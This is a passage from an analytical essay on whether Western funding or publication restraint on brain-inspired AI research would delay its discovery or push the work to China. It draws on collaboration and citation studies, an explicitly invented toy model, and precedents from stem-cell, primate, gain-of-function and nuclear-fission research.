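For their 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues ran an online survey from 5 January to 4 March that year. They sent 42 questions, translated into Chinese, to 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 people who worked on AI or neuroscience more generally. Of those who answered, 86 per cent had studied or worked abroad, for one to two years on average, and 88 per cent considered foreign collaboration important to their research. Among the specialists, 96 per cent had studied or worked abroad, 63 per cent called foreign collaboration extremely important, and only 4 per cent had foreign funding.

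Only 49 people completed the survey, a response rate of 5.8 per cent, and 24 of them were specialists. The 4 per cent with foreign funding was therefore one person. Reminders went out during the Spring Festival holiday, and the survey coincided with the first outbreak of Covid-19. Even a random sample of 49 would have a margin of error of about ten points either side of the 86 per cent, and this sample wasn't random. Scientists who have worked in the United States are probably more likely to answer an American university's questionnaire than those who have never left China, so the survey may well exaggerate foreign ties.

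That bias matters less for two other answers. Weak basic research was named as an obstacle to China's new AI programme by 92 per cent of respondents, and a lack of funding by only 16 per cent. The gap is too wide to be due to sampling error. If the respondents were right, Western basic research was making up for a weakness that money alone had not fixed, and Chinese funders could not have replaced cancelled Western projects just by spending more. Both points favour restraint. But the answers are almost seven years old, and much of the evidence since then suggests that the weakness has lessened.

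### Advisers, shared data and returning scientists

The same study found foreign ties throughout the main institutions. The Academy of Sciences' Shanghai brain centre had an advisory committee of ten scientists from universities such as Harvard, Stanford and University College London. The Institute of Automation's centre for brain-inspired intelligence had 15 foreign advisers. The institute also ran joint laboratories with universities in Australia, France, Switzerland, Hong Kong and Singapore, and sent more than 320 staff abroad on short visits each year.

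An advisory committee is weak evidence of dependence, because its famous members may contribute little besides prestige. Shared data is better evidence. Fudan University in Shanghai said it had the world's largest brain science database, with access to the Human Connectome Project, an American collection of brain scans, and to Britain's Biobank. A laboratory that lost such access would have to scan thousands of people itself.

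China also recruited heavily from abroad. In 2016 the Communist Party's personnel department listed 129 fields for this recruitment and put brain-inspired computing third in the first category, behind two branches of mathematics. At one of the Academy of Sciences' brain laboratories, 17 of the 32 staff had come through official talent schemes. Hannas and colleagues profiled 20 leading Chinese researchers in the field. According to their biographies, about 15 had studied or worked abroad, mostly in the West.

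Zhu Songchun of BIGAI is the best-known returnee. He spent 28 years in the United States and received grants from the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation before moving back to China in August 2020, according to The Guardian. CSET reports that BIGAI has since hired about 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, several of them trained under US government programmes. American public money therefore helped pay to train some of the researchers at one of China's most ambitious AGI projects.

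Zhu's move is also the closest this field has to a case of displacement. NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates To China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry* lists American scrutiny and shrinking funding opportunities among his reasons for leaving, along with the resources China offered him. His work didn't become harder to fund because anyone was trying to slow down AI, but a scientist who can't get a grant may not care much whether the funder acted out of suspicion or concern about safety.

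Zhu's move is only one case and doesn't show how much Chinese research depends on people like him. In a later study, CSET looked for foreign affiliations in its set of 850 Chinese papers on general AI and found American ones on 66 papers, about 8 per cent, and British ones on 18. UCLA, Zhu's old university, appeared 28 times, far more often than any other foreign institution. CSET concluded that foreign contributions support the research but are not its main drivers.

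That conclusion is sound for co-authorship, but it applies less to ideas, because a paper written entirely in Beijing can use a method from Princeton. The reference lists would show such borrowing, but CSET did not have the resources to go through them all.

### What happened when Washington limited collaboration

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. Joint projects between American and Chinese researchers became harder to fund and riskier to join, until the department ended the campaign in early 2022. This let economists study what Chinese researchers lost when Americans withdrew.

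*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, the researchers with American partners lost about 6 per cent of their yearly citations and about 9 per cent of their papers in top journals, relative to the other group. They found new co-authors, but these were not as good. The losses were largest in fields that Americans dominate and among the most productive scientists.

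The effect also depended on the role the Americans had played. In most laboratory sciences, the senior scientist who directs the work is listed last. Chinese researchers who had relied on Americans in that position published 23 per cent fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles saw almost no change. It seems that the main loss was senior guidance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that returning scientists bring tacit knowledge with them, such as which research questions are worth asking.

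The effect on China as a whole was modest, and the country's output kept rising. The researchers Aghion and colleagues tracked account for a fall of only about 1 per cent in China's top-journal papers. If everyone else with American partners was affected in proportion, the loss would be closer to 20 per cent for top journals and 4 per cent for all publications, but this is a rough extrapolation.

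Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and estimated a considerably smaller effect. Flynn and colleagues (2024), whose results Aghion and colleagues summarise, grouped Chinese researchers by whether they cited American or British work and found that both groups' productivity followed a similar path after 2018. This comparison is more relevant to publication restraint because it concerns what researchers read. But Chinese scientists could still read every American paper during the period studied, so none of these studies shows what would happen if American researchers stopped publishing them.

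Brain-inspired AI probably depends on Western work more than the average Chinese field does. American programmes have produced the most detailed brain maps, and the effect that Aghion and colleagues measured was strongest in fields where Americans led. They also found weakly significant evidence that the researchers who lost American partners became less likely to publish in basic-science journals. That result is relevant here because the search for the cortex's learning method is basic science.

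Collaboration has continued to shrink as a share of Chinese research. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 74 critical technologies in 2016, but now take part in slightly more than a quarter. Other Western governments have also reduced their support for collaboration. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, provided £112 million for joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. In machine learning, the share of papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links to fewer papers written jointly by Chinese and American authors.

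China has contributed to the separation. The Quincy Institute notes that China's 13th Five-Year Plan, for 2016 to 2020, had a dedicated programme for international scientific cooperation, but neither plan since has a separate section on it. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, linked their handbook to a US database of sanctioned entities, which appeared to bar dozens of Chinese organisations. China's main scientific association withdrew travel money for Chinese researchers and called for a boycott. Two other Chinese associations urged their members not to submit papers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

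Not all of the decline is the result of politics. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that between 2018 and 2022 the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell in every field she could analyse, including nursing and dentistry, which raise few security concerns. She attributes this mostly to purely Chinese research growing faster than joint research. In the two parent fields of brain-inspired AI, the share fell by 11.5 percentage points in neuroscience and by 3 to 6 points in computer science.

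Wagner's citation figures show why China needs its partners less than it did. In 2018, papers by Chinese authors alone received about 15 per cent fewer citations than the world average for their field and year. By 2025 they had reached the average. Joint papers still receive more than 1.7 times the average, though some of that gap must exist because the best Chinese scientists attract foreign partners most easily.

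### Who cites whom

Citations give a rough idea of whose results people use. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022, allowing for distance and for how much each city publishes. Chinese papers had a much stronger tendency to cite American work than American papers had to cite Chinese work. American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, and the pattern held across disciplines. On this evidence, ideas mostly flowed from the United States to China.

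In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) used more recent data, up to 2025, to test the common suspicion that Chinese scientists inflate one another's citation counts. They shuffled the citations at random to see how often Chinese papers would cite other Chinese papers by chance, given how many there now are. Chinese papers cite each other more often than chance would predict, as do papers from every major country they examined, but the excess has been shrinking for well over a decade. All three researchers work in China, two at the Academy of Sciences' library, and had funding from a project for the 15th Five-Year Plan, but their method is reasonable.

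The unadjusted share of references in Chinese papers that point to other Chinese papers is at least as important for the question of restraint. It has risen sharply and is approaching the American level. Chinese scientists seem quite willing to use foreign work, but they now have far more Chinese work to choose from, so losing any given Western paper probably matters less than it did in 2010.

Deng and colleagues also measured how far a paper displaces the earlier work it builds on, by checking whether later authors cite the paper without citing its sources. Chinese papers are catching up with Western ones on this measure. It is a crude test of originality, and the comparison covers all of science, not brain-inspired AI specifically. Still, the result suggests that China can do more than improve on other people's inventions.

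Western work could also reach China indirectly. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Joint papers and citations between China and the United States increased over that period, but fell further and further below the number expected for two countries that publish so much. Meanwhile, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both countries. If American journals delayed a result that French and Japanese groups already knew about, Chinese researchers might well hear of it from those groups.

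### Do ideas now flow west?

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that since about 2019, the average Chinese AI paper has received more citations than the average American one. This doesn't show that the Chinese papers are better, because more than half of their citations come from China, where a large research community produces many citations of its own. The Economist reported that NeurIPS in December 2025 was the first at which more papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe.

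China's clearest contribution to Western research is its researchers. In 2020 the Paulson Institute estimated that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent and that most of them worked for American companies and universities, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The dependence is mutual, though China's is greater. Aghion and colleagues found that about a third of American papers in top journals have an author with a current or past Chinese affiliation, while about half of China's top papers have an author with an American one.

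The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, tracked researchers of Chinese origin who had presented at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2019 and then worked at American institutions. Of 100 such researchers, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to China and 3 had moved elsewhere. But Carnegie described those who returned to China as having very high impact. If a small team could make the discovery, as Byrnes thinks, the 10 who went to China could matter more than the 87 who stayed.

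China also needs returnees less than it did. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 there were plenty of opportunities in China. Building language models takes large-scale engineering skill, however, and it isn't obvious that the same training prepares people to find a learning rule in brain data.

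If Western scientists learn from Chinese papers, even Flourish could benefit from research displaced to China, as long as Chinese laboratories kept publishing it.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. All of the numbers are invented. Suppose that three groups are looking for the brain's learning method, and that each has a fixed chance of finding it in any given year:

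- Western public research has a chance *w* of 2 per cent.
- Western firms have a chance *p* of 1 per cent.
- China has a chance *c* of 1 per cent from its own efforts, plus a contribution from Western public research that equals *s* times *w*.

Here *s* stands for spillover. If *s* is 0.5, each percentage point of Western public research adds half a point to China's chance, so *c* is 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 2 per cent. The three chances add up to 5 per cent a year, so the average wait is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 years. China's chance of being first is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent.

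If Western funders halve *w* to 1 per cent, and *d* (displacement) is the share of the lost work that reappears in China, China's chance becomes (1 + 0.5 × 1 + *d*) per cent. The last row of the table shows publication restraint instead, with *w* unchanged and *s* cut to 0.25.

| Invented case | China's yearly chance | Total yearly chance | Average wait | China is first | China is first within 20 years |
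|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 2% | 5% | 20 years | 40% | 26% |
| Funding halved, *d* = 0 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 28.6 years | 43% | 22% |
| Funding halved, *d* = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 25 years | 50% | 28% |
| Funding halved, *d* = 1 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 22.2 years | 56% | 33% |
| Publication restraint, *s* = 0.25 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 22.2 years | 33% | 20% |

For each point of Western research that is cancelled, China loses *s* points because it has less Western work to build on, and gains *d* points because Chinese institutions take up some of the cancelled work. China's pace therefore falls only if *d* is less than *s*. The world also loses the original point, so its pace falls as long as *d* is less than 1 + *s*. With *s* at 0.5, Chinese institutions would have to take up one and a half times the cancelled work before restraint stopped delaying the discovery. For that to happen, restraint would have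 to set off a new programme in China much larger than the one it ended in the West.

Displacement can easily make China more likely to win the race, but it would have to be very large to stop restraint from causing a delay. In this model, for any *s* below 1, halving the funding raises China's chance of being first even if none of the work moves there, because the cut slows the West more than China. On the model's assumptions, someone who cares only about who gets there first should therefore oppose funding restraint, however small the displacement, while someone who expects every builder to lose control should favour it even if all of the cancelled work moves to China.

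The last column is useful for people between those positions, who fear a Chinese discovery soon more than one in the distant future. If China takes up less than about 30 per cent of the lost work, its chance of making the discovery first within 20 years falls, even though its chance of eventually being first rises.

Publication restraint delays the discovery by only about two years, but it cuts China's chance of being first from 40 to 33 per cent. This suits someone whose main fear is an AGI controlled by Beijing. It does much less for someone who fears any brain-like AGI, because Western laboratories continue their research at full speed.

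### What the calculation leaves out

Secrecy would also slow Western groups, because they learn from one another. If publication restraint reduced *w* from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the average wait would be about 26 years instead of 22, and China's chance of being first would be 35 per cent. Western firms use public research as well. If half of their 1 per cent chance came from it, halving public research would cut that chance to 0.75 per cent. With *d* at 0.5, the wait would grow from 25 years to nearly 27, but China's chance of being first would rise from 50 to 53 per cent.

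The cancelled work could also move to Western companies rather than to China. If they took up half of it and published nothing, the average wait would again be 25 years, but China's chance of being first would be 38 per cent, slightly lower than without restraint. Flourish's $500 million makes this at least as plausible as displacement to China. People who worry mainly about China would consider this a good outcome, but public funders would have shifted the work to companies they can't supervise.

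The model treats spillover (*s*) and displacement (*d*) as independent, but they are probably correlated. The institutions that benefit most from Western papers are likely to be those with the skills to take over Western projects. Xu Bo's Institute of Automation would presumably rank high on both. High spillover would therefore be less reassuring than the formula suggests, because high displacement might come with it.

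A fixed yearly chance of discovery is another simplification, because knowledge accumulates. If most of the necessary research is already published, as Byrnes suspects, China would lose little by missing future Western papers, and *s* would be small even if it was large in the past. If the discovery still needs several new experimental results that only a few Western laboratories can produce, *s* might be close to 1 or even above it.

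The model also leaves out how governments would react. China could respond to Western secrecy with its own. CSET warned in its study of the 850 papers that hiding research can lead each side to false assumptions about the other, as in the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The model covers only dates and winners, and omits the harm restraint does to the scientists themselves. Aghion and colleagues note that American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners lost about as much from the China Initiative, per person, as the Chinese researchers did.

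### How to measure spillover and displacement

In the starting case, China and Western public research each have a yearly chance of 2 per cent, so *s* is also the share of China's pace that comes from Western work. If *s* is 0.5, China would progress half as fast without that work. Half is about the share of China's top-journal papers that have an American connection, but it is much higher than one would estimate from CSET's count of foreign affiliations. If the true share were a quarter, China would gain from funding restraint if it took up more than a quarter of the cancelled work.

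A good first step would be to go through the reference lists of Chinese papers on biologically plausible learning rules and record which of the methods, datasets and software the papers rely on came from the West, leaving out Western work cited only in passing. It would also help to know how long Chinese groups take to follow up a Western result. If they typically publish an extension within six months, they are using the result, but if they publish much the same result at the same time, they would probably have found it anyway.

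Neither measure would show what Chinese laboratories could do without the Western work, because the laboratories might find a substitute. To find that out, someone would have to repeat Aghion and colleagues' comparison for computational neuroscience alone, where the numbers are small. A new version of the 2020 survey, with several hundred replies and a question about which foreign results people had used, would be cheap by comparison.

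Displacement is harder to measure, but the recent fall in US neuroscience grants has created something like a natural experiment. The fall had nothing to do with AI, and some topics must have lost more than others. Over the next few years, researchers could check whether Chinese grants, job advertisements and new laboratories grew faster in the topics that lost the most US funding, and where the American scientists who lost their grants went. This would require the National Natural Science Foundation of China to publish more detail than it does now, or someone to assemble the figures project by project.

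Even a good estimate based on these cuts might understate how much work Western restraint would shift to China, because the cuts came without the kind of safety warning that might convince Chinese officials the research was promising.

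## What happened when countries restrained research alone

Governments and scientists have held back other research without waiting for foreign rivals to agree. The United States limited public money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001 and for the riskiest virus experiments in 2014. Europe has been moving away from research on monkeys for more than a decade, and parts of the American government now want to do the same. Around the start of World War II, physicists tried to keep papers on nuclear fission out of print. Of these cases, only the one on stem cells has good statistics.

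### Stem cells and the American funding limits

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and laboratories obtained them by destroying embryos. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, but not for making or studying new ones. Most of the existing lines contained traces of mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treatments. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, but they had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

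In *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), Owen-Smith and McCormick reviewed 1,392 papers published between late 1998 and the end of 2004 and found only 132 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. Among the later papers in that group whose journals they could rank, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from mixed teams. The gap after 2002 was statistically significant. But American institutions were still joining the field at about the same rate as foreign ones, and made up 21 of the 50 newcomers in 2004. Owen-Smith and McCormick called the gap "surmountable" but warned of trouble ahead.

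A count like this can't separate the policy's effect from other changes in science, such as the growth of research in Asia. To account for such changes, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, but no government restricted RNAi. For each year, they counted the papers by American and by foreign authors that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi.

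In a simplified example, Americans and foreigners write equal numbers of follow-up papers on each subject before 2001. Afterwards they still do so on RNAi, but Americans write only 60 papers on stem cells for every 100 foreign ones. The method would attribute the missing 40 per cent to the policy. The actual estimate was a shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent. The shortfall was largest at first, with American output 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 itself, there was no statistically detectable gap.

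The recovery happened mainly at rich universities. The top 25 research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then caught up almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign partners also helped, since the number of papers Americans wrote with them dipped only in 2001. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, but by 2007 American states were providing $250 million for this research, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, spent $88 million on it in 2008. The restriction may therefore have increased total funding.

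Vakili and colleagues found that the limits had no significant effect on the overall amount of American research up to 2010. The United States had 34 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells and the same share of papers on RNAi. But the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* describes a study in which Americans had 36 per cent of the stem cell papers and 47 per cent of those on RNAi. That study assigned each paper to its lead scientist's country, whereas Vakili and colleagues credited every country on a paper, so an American who joined a project led from Israel still counted for the United States. *The race is on* found that American output slowed relative to foreign output between 2008 and 2010, but President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, so they can explain only part of the slowdown.

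#### Did the work go abroad?

The American shortfall is measured against other countries, so it could mean that Americans did less, that foreigners did more, or both. Furman and colleagues also tested for a general rise in stem cell research relative to RNAi, separate from the American drop, and found no statistically significant one. If foreign laboratories had rushed to fill the gap, such a rise should have shown up. This is not conclusive, because RNAi research was also growing fast. Papers citing its founding work went from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004, so stem cell research could have grown very fast and still only kept pace with RNAi.

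The signs that work moved abroad are clearer for the creation of new cell lines, which Bush's policy targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of this work was about 6 per cent lower than the American share of the field as a whole. Countries with permissive rules had a share about 5 per cent higher than their share of the field, and the difference was much larger from 2002 to 2005. However, shares add up to 100 per cent, so if Americans write fewer papers, everyone else's share rises even if other countries publish no more than before.

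China had permissive laws but doesn't seem to have been the main beneficiary. It produced 6 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 11 per cent of those on other stem cells and 13 per cent of those on RNAi. The countries that did unusually well were smaller ones, such as Israel, Singapore and South Korea, and Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson from the beginning. In interviews for a doctoral thesis that Vakili and colleagues quote, researchers in China, India and Brazil said American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference in the field. That opportunity evidently didn't make China a leader within ten years, although Chinese science is far stronger now.

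The stem cell case suggests that cancelled public research on brain-inspired AI would mostly reappear in the same country under private funding. It might reappear faster than stem cell research did, because Flourish and Astera already have their money, while Harvard had to raise its own after the policy took effect. A toy model of cortical learning also doesn't need a separate building. The stem cell researchers who switched to private money kept publishing, but a company might not publish its work.

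The later history is more encouraging for people who would rather steer research than refuse to do it. In January 2026, NIH paused approval of new embryonic stem cell lines while it reviewed whether scientists still need them (NIH, 2026). The pause will probably push little research elsewhere, because scientists can keep using 503 lines that NIH has already approved and have been moving to adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. NIH's support for embryonic lines has been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for reprogrammed cells keeps growing. Researchers had largely lost interest in new embryonic lines before the pause because reprogrammed cells worked about as well.

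### Monkeys, Tübingen and Shanghai

The retreat from primate research is the closest of the four cases to restraint on brain-inspired AI, since it concerns brain research and much of the growth elsewhere has been in China. The best-known scientist involved is Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, who studies perception by recording from single neurons and scanning whole brains at the same time. In September 2014 an animal rights group published footage that an infiltrator had filmed in his laboratory. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* reports that some 800 people gathered outside to demand an end to the experiments, and that he and his family received death threats.

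In 2015 Nikos Logothetis announced that he would stop working with monkeys and switch to rodents. A court dismissed a case against him under German animal welfare law in December 2018. A little over a year later he said that he was moving his research to China with several colleagues, according to Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). Speaking of Research, which campaigns in defence of animal experiments, blames the Max Planck Society for failing to support him. The society, which had suspended some of his management duties, called that view "incomplete and one-sided" (Max Planck Society, 2018).

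No government had banned his work. The society said in 2015 that it would keep funding research on primates elsewhere, according to Research Professional News. Public hostility, legal trouble and a quarrel with his employer together drove him out. A researcher whose field became known as a route to uncontrollable AI might face all three even if no funder cancelled a grant.

Logothetis has co-directed the International Center for Primate Brain Research in Shanghai since 2021, according to *Prof. Dr. Nikos K. Logothetis*, a profile by Leopoldina, the German academy of sciences. He works there with Pu Muming. The profile lists plasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, as a particular focus of his research. So German hostility to monkey experiments helped bring an expert on the living primate cortex to one of the Chinese scientists most interested in how it learns. He took up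 the Shanghai post about six years after the announcement in Tübingen, which is a long interruption for one laboratory and a partial success for someone who wants to delay the discovery.

It is harder to say how much other work has moved. Laboratories in the European Union used nearly 10,000 primates in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011, according to The Scientist's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal*. But these figures include drug testing by companies, and a fall in Europe doesn't show that the experiments moved to China. Stefan Treue, who runs a primate laboratory in Germany, described the migration of research as a risk, which doesn't show how much has occurred. The decline continues, and the Dutch Senate has ordered the national primate centre to shift its public funding away from primate experiments by 2030, according to The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primates*.

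China would probably have expanded anyway. Hannas and colleagues listed the world's largest supply of laboratory primates and a "more permissive experimental ethos" among its advantages in brain research. Some Western scientists went there for opportunities they had never had at home. Guoping Feng of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, looked for Chinese partners to create monkeys with a mutation linked to autism, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically engineered monkeys?*. China also stopped exporting research monkeys in 2020, according to ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain*. That made experiments harder elsewhere, whatever Western governments decided.

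In *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, published in The Transmitter, a group of primate researchers counted 23 government-backed monkey facilities in China and 7 national centres in the United States. They argued that China values this research partly for its use in AI. They have a stake in the comparison, and the number of facilities is a poor measure of the quality of the science.

#### American decisions in 2025 and 2026

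Several American agencies have recently turned against animal research. The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop ‘primate’ from their name* (2026) lists the main steps:

- In April 2025 NIH said it would reduce the use of animals in the research it funds, and in July that it would no longer invite proposals exclusively for animal studies.
- In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that it intended to end its monkey research.
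- In December 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to stop all imports of primates for research.
- In February 2026 the university that runs the Oregon primate centre began talks with NIH about turning it into an animal sanctuary.

By July 2026, four of the seven national centres had dropped the word "primate" from their names, at least on their websites. The director of the Washington centre explained that reviewers seemed to be judging grants by single words.

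Not all of this affects brain research. The CDC's roughly 200 macaques were for work on infectious diseases such as HIV, according to Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program*. In the month the Oregon talks began, Congress also gave the primate centres $30 million to renovate or build facilities, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes flat budgets and growing political pressure at the centres while China builds up its own centres. It is too soon to know whether American primate researchers will follow Logothetis.

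Scientists who don't move may still work with Chinese laboratories. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* describes an international project whose members include David Kleinfeld of the University of California San Diego and Andrew Parker, who works in Magdeburg, Germany. Pu told the magazine that imaging facilities in three Chinese cities give the country an advantage. Scientists there also face fewer obstacles to invasive experiments on living monkeys. A project like this gives China foreign expertise in exchange for data, so the West loses less than if the same work moved to a closed laboratory.

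The monkey research case applies well to brain-inspired AI research that needs animals, recordings or brain tissue, but less well to testing learning rules in software, which researchers can do without moving to Shanghai. The reasons for restraint also differ. People objected to monkey experiments because of the harm to the monkeys. Chinese officials could learn nothing from those objections about the value of the results, but they might from a warning about superintelligence.

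### Viruses and the 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes to find out what might let it cause a pandemic. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both using American public money, produced forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods but later changed its mind, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

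In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped about twenty NIH projects, roughly half of which later won exemptions. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review process.

Nobody seems to have measured what flu research moved abroad, although economists did this for stem cell research. The best-known researchers, Fouchier and Kawaoka, appear to have waited. They stayed where they were, and by early 2019 American officials had approved funding for both to resume. China had its own programme before the pause. In 2013 Chen Hualan's group in Harbin published experiments with 127 hybrids of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic flu, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. The group may have continued or expanded this work after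 2014, but it did not take the work over from Americans.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology built hybrid bat coronaviruses during the pause, partly with NIH money that came through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, and NIH was able to keep funding the work because it decided in 2016 that the pause's definition didn't cover the planned experiments. People who believe that the pause pushed research to China usually cite the institute, but this history doesn't show that work moved there because laboratories in the United States had to stop.

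President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 was meant to close that gap. It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, suspends such funding at home until a new policy is ready, and calls for a plan to deal with research the government doesn't fund. NIH then suspended dozens of projects. Virology papers often take a year or more to appear, so it's too early to tell from publication counts whether the work has gone elsewhere.

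The order's ban on foreign grants would affect almost nothing in brain-inspired AI, since Chinese specialists seem to get hardly any foreign funding. The difficulty of defining which research to stop is more relevant. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and a short list of dangerous properties, yet officials still exempted about half the projects and disagreed with critics over others. A funder who wanted to stop "research that might reveal how the cortex learns" would have no comparably specific list to start from.

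Virologists also had few other sources of funding. Experiments with dangerous flu strains need expensive containment laboratories, and hardly any company wants the results, so a public funder could delay the work for three years. No Western government has that much control over research on cortical learning.

### Fission and the attempt at silence

The best test of publication restraint is physicists' attempt to withhold papers on nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released spare neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which could perhaps be used to make a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was likely to look for the neutrons, and suggested not publishing such results. Szilard and his American colleagues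 withheld their own papers, and British physicists were willing to cooperate.

Joliot refused. His team had already reported the extra neutrons in *Nature* in March, and he replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because part of the story had reached the American press. The Americans then published their own neutron papers on 15 April. A week later Joliot's team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split. (The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough.)

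Two days after the French estimate appeared, Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, and a colleague wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Before the end of the month, officials in Berlin had held a first meeting of physicists on uranium. Other people had also brought the subject to the German government, so secrecy in Paris might have delayed the German work by only weeks or months. But Joliot's refusal alone ended the agreement, even though almost everyone else who mattered was ready to join.

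A second attempt worked better. In June 1940 an American journal, *Physical Review*, published the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee to which journal editors could send sensitive papers before publishing them. Scientists kept their claim to priority because the journals recorded when each withheld paper arrived and published it after the war. The scientists who discovered plutonium in early 1941 submitted their report within weeks, and it appeared in 1946.

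Secrecy probably kept the German programme from correcting at least one error. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite that was apparently impure and got a discouraging result. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was far scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this harmed the programme, but Bothe would have seen from a published American figure that something was wrong with his own.

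American secrecy about fission also gave a Soviet physicist evidence of a bomb project. In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits by itself and reported it in *Physical Review*. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then serving in the Soviet air force, went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

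Flyorov's letter may not have changed anything. Soviet spies had reported on Britain's bomb research by the autumn of 1941, which was stronger evidence than a lack of journal articles. Stalin's government approved new work on uranium in September 1942, but the surviving record doesn't show how much Flyorov contributed to that decision. His inference is still good evidence that an expert can detect secret research from a gap in publications, because he relied on the journals alone and was right.

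The wartime system had advantages that a similar effort in brain research would lack today. A few dozen physicists, many of whom knew one another, did most of the important work and sent it to a handful of journals. Their fear of Hitler also gave them a reason to cooperate. Neuroscientists now number in the tens of thousands and can post papers online without an editor's approval. A single company or institute could keep a secret about cortical learning for a while, as the wartime laboratories did, but keeping one across the whole field would require something like Breit's committee and almost everyone's consent.

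The fission case is also a poor model for people who want nobody to build brain-like AGI. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany while his own side kept working, and it built the bomb. Publication restraint was part of a race, and the secrecy made it harder for scientists outside the project to debate whether to finish the bomb.

### What made work move

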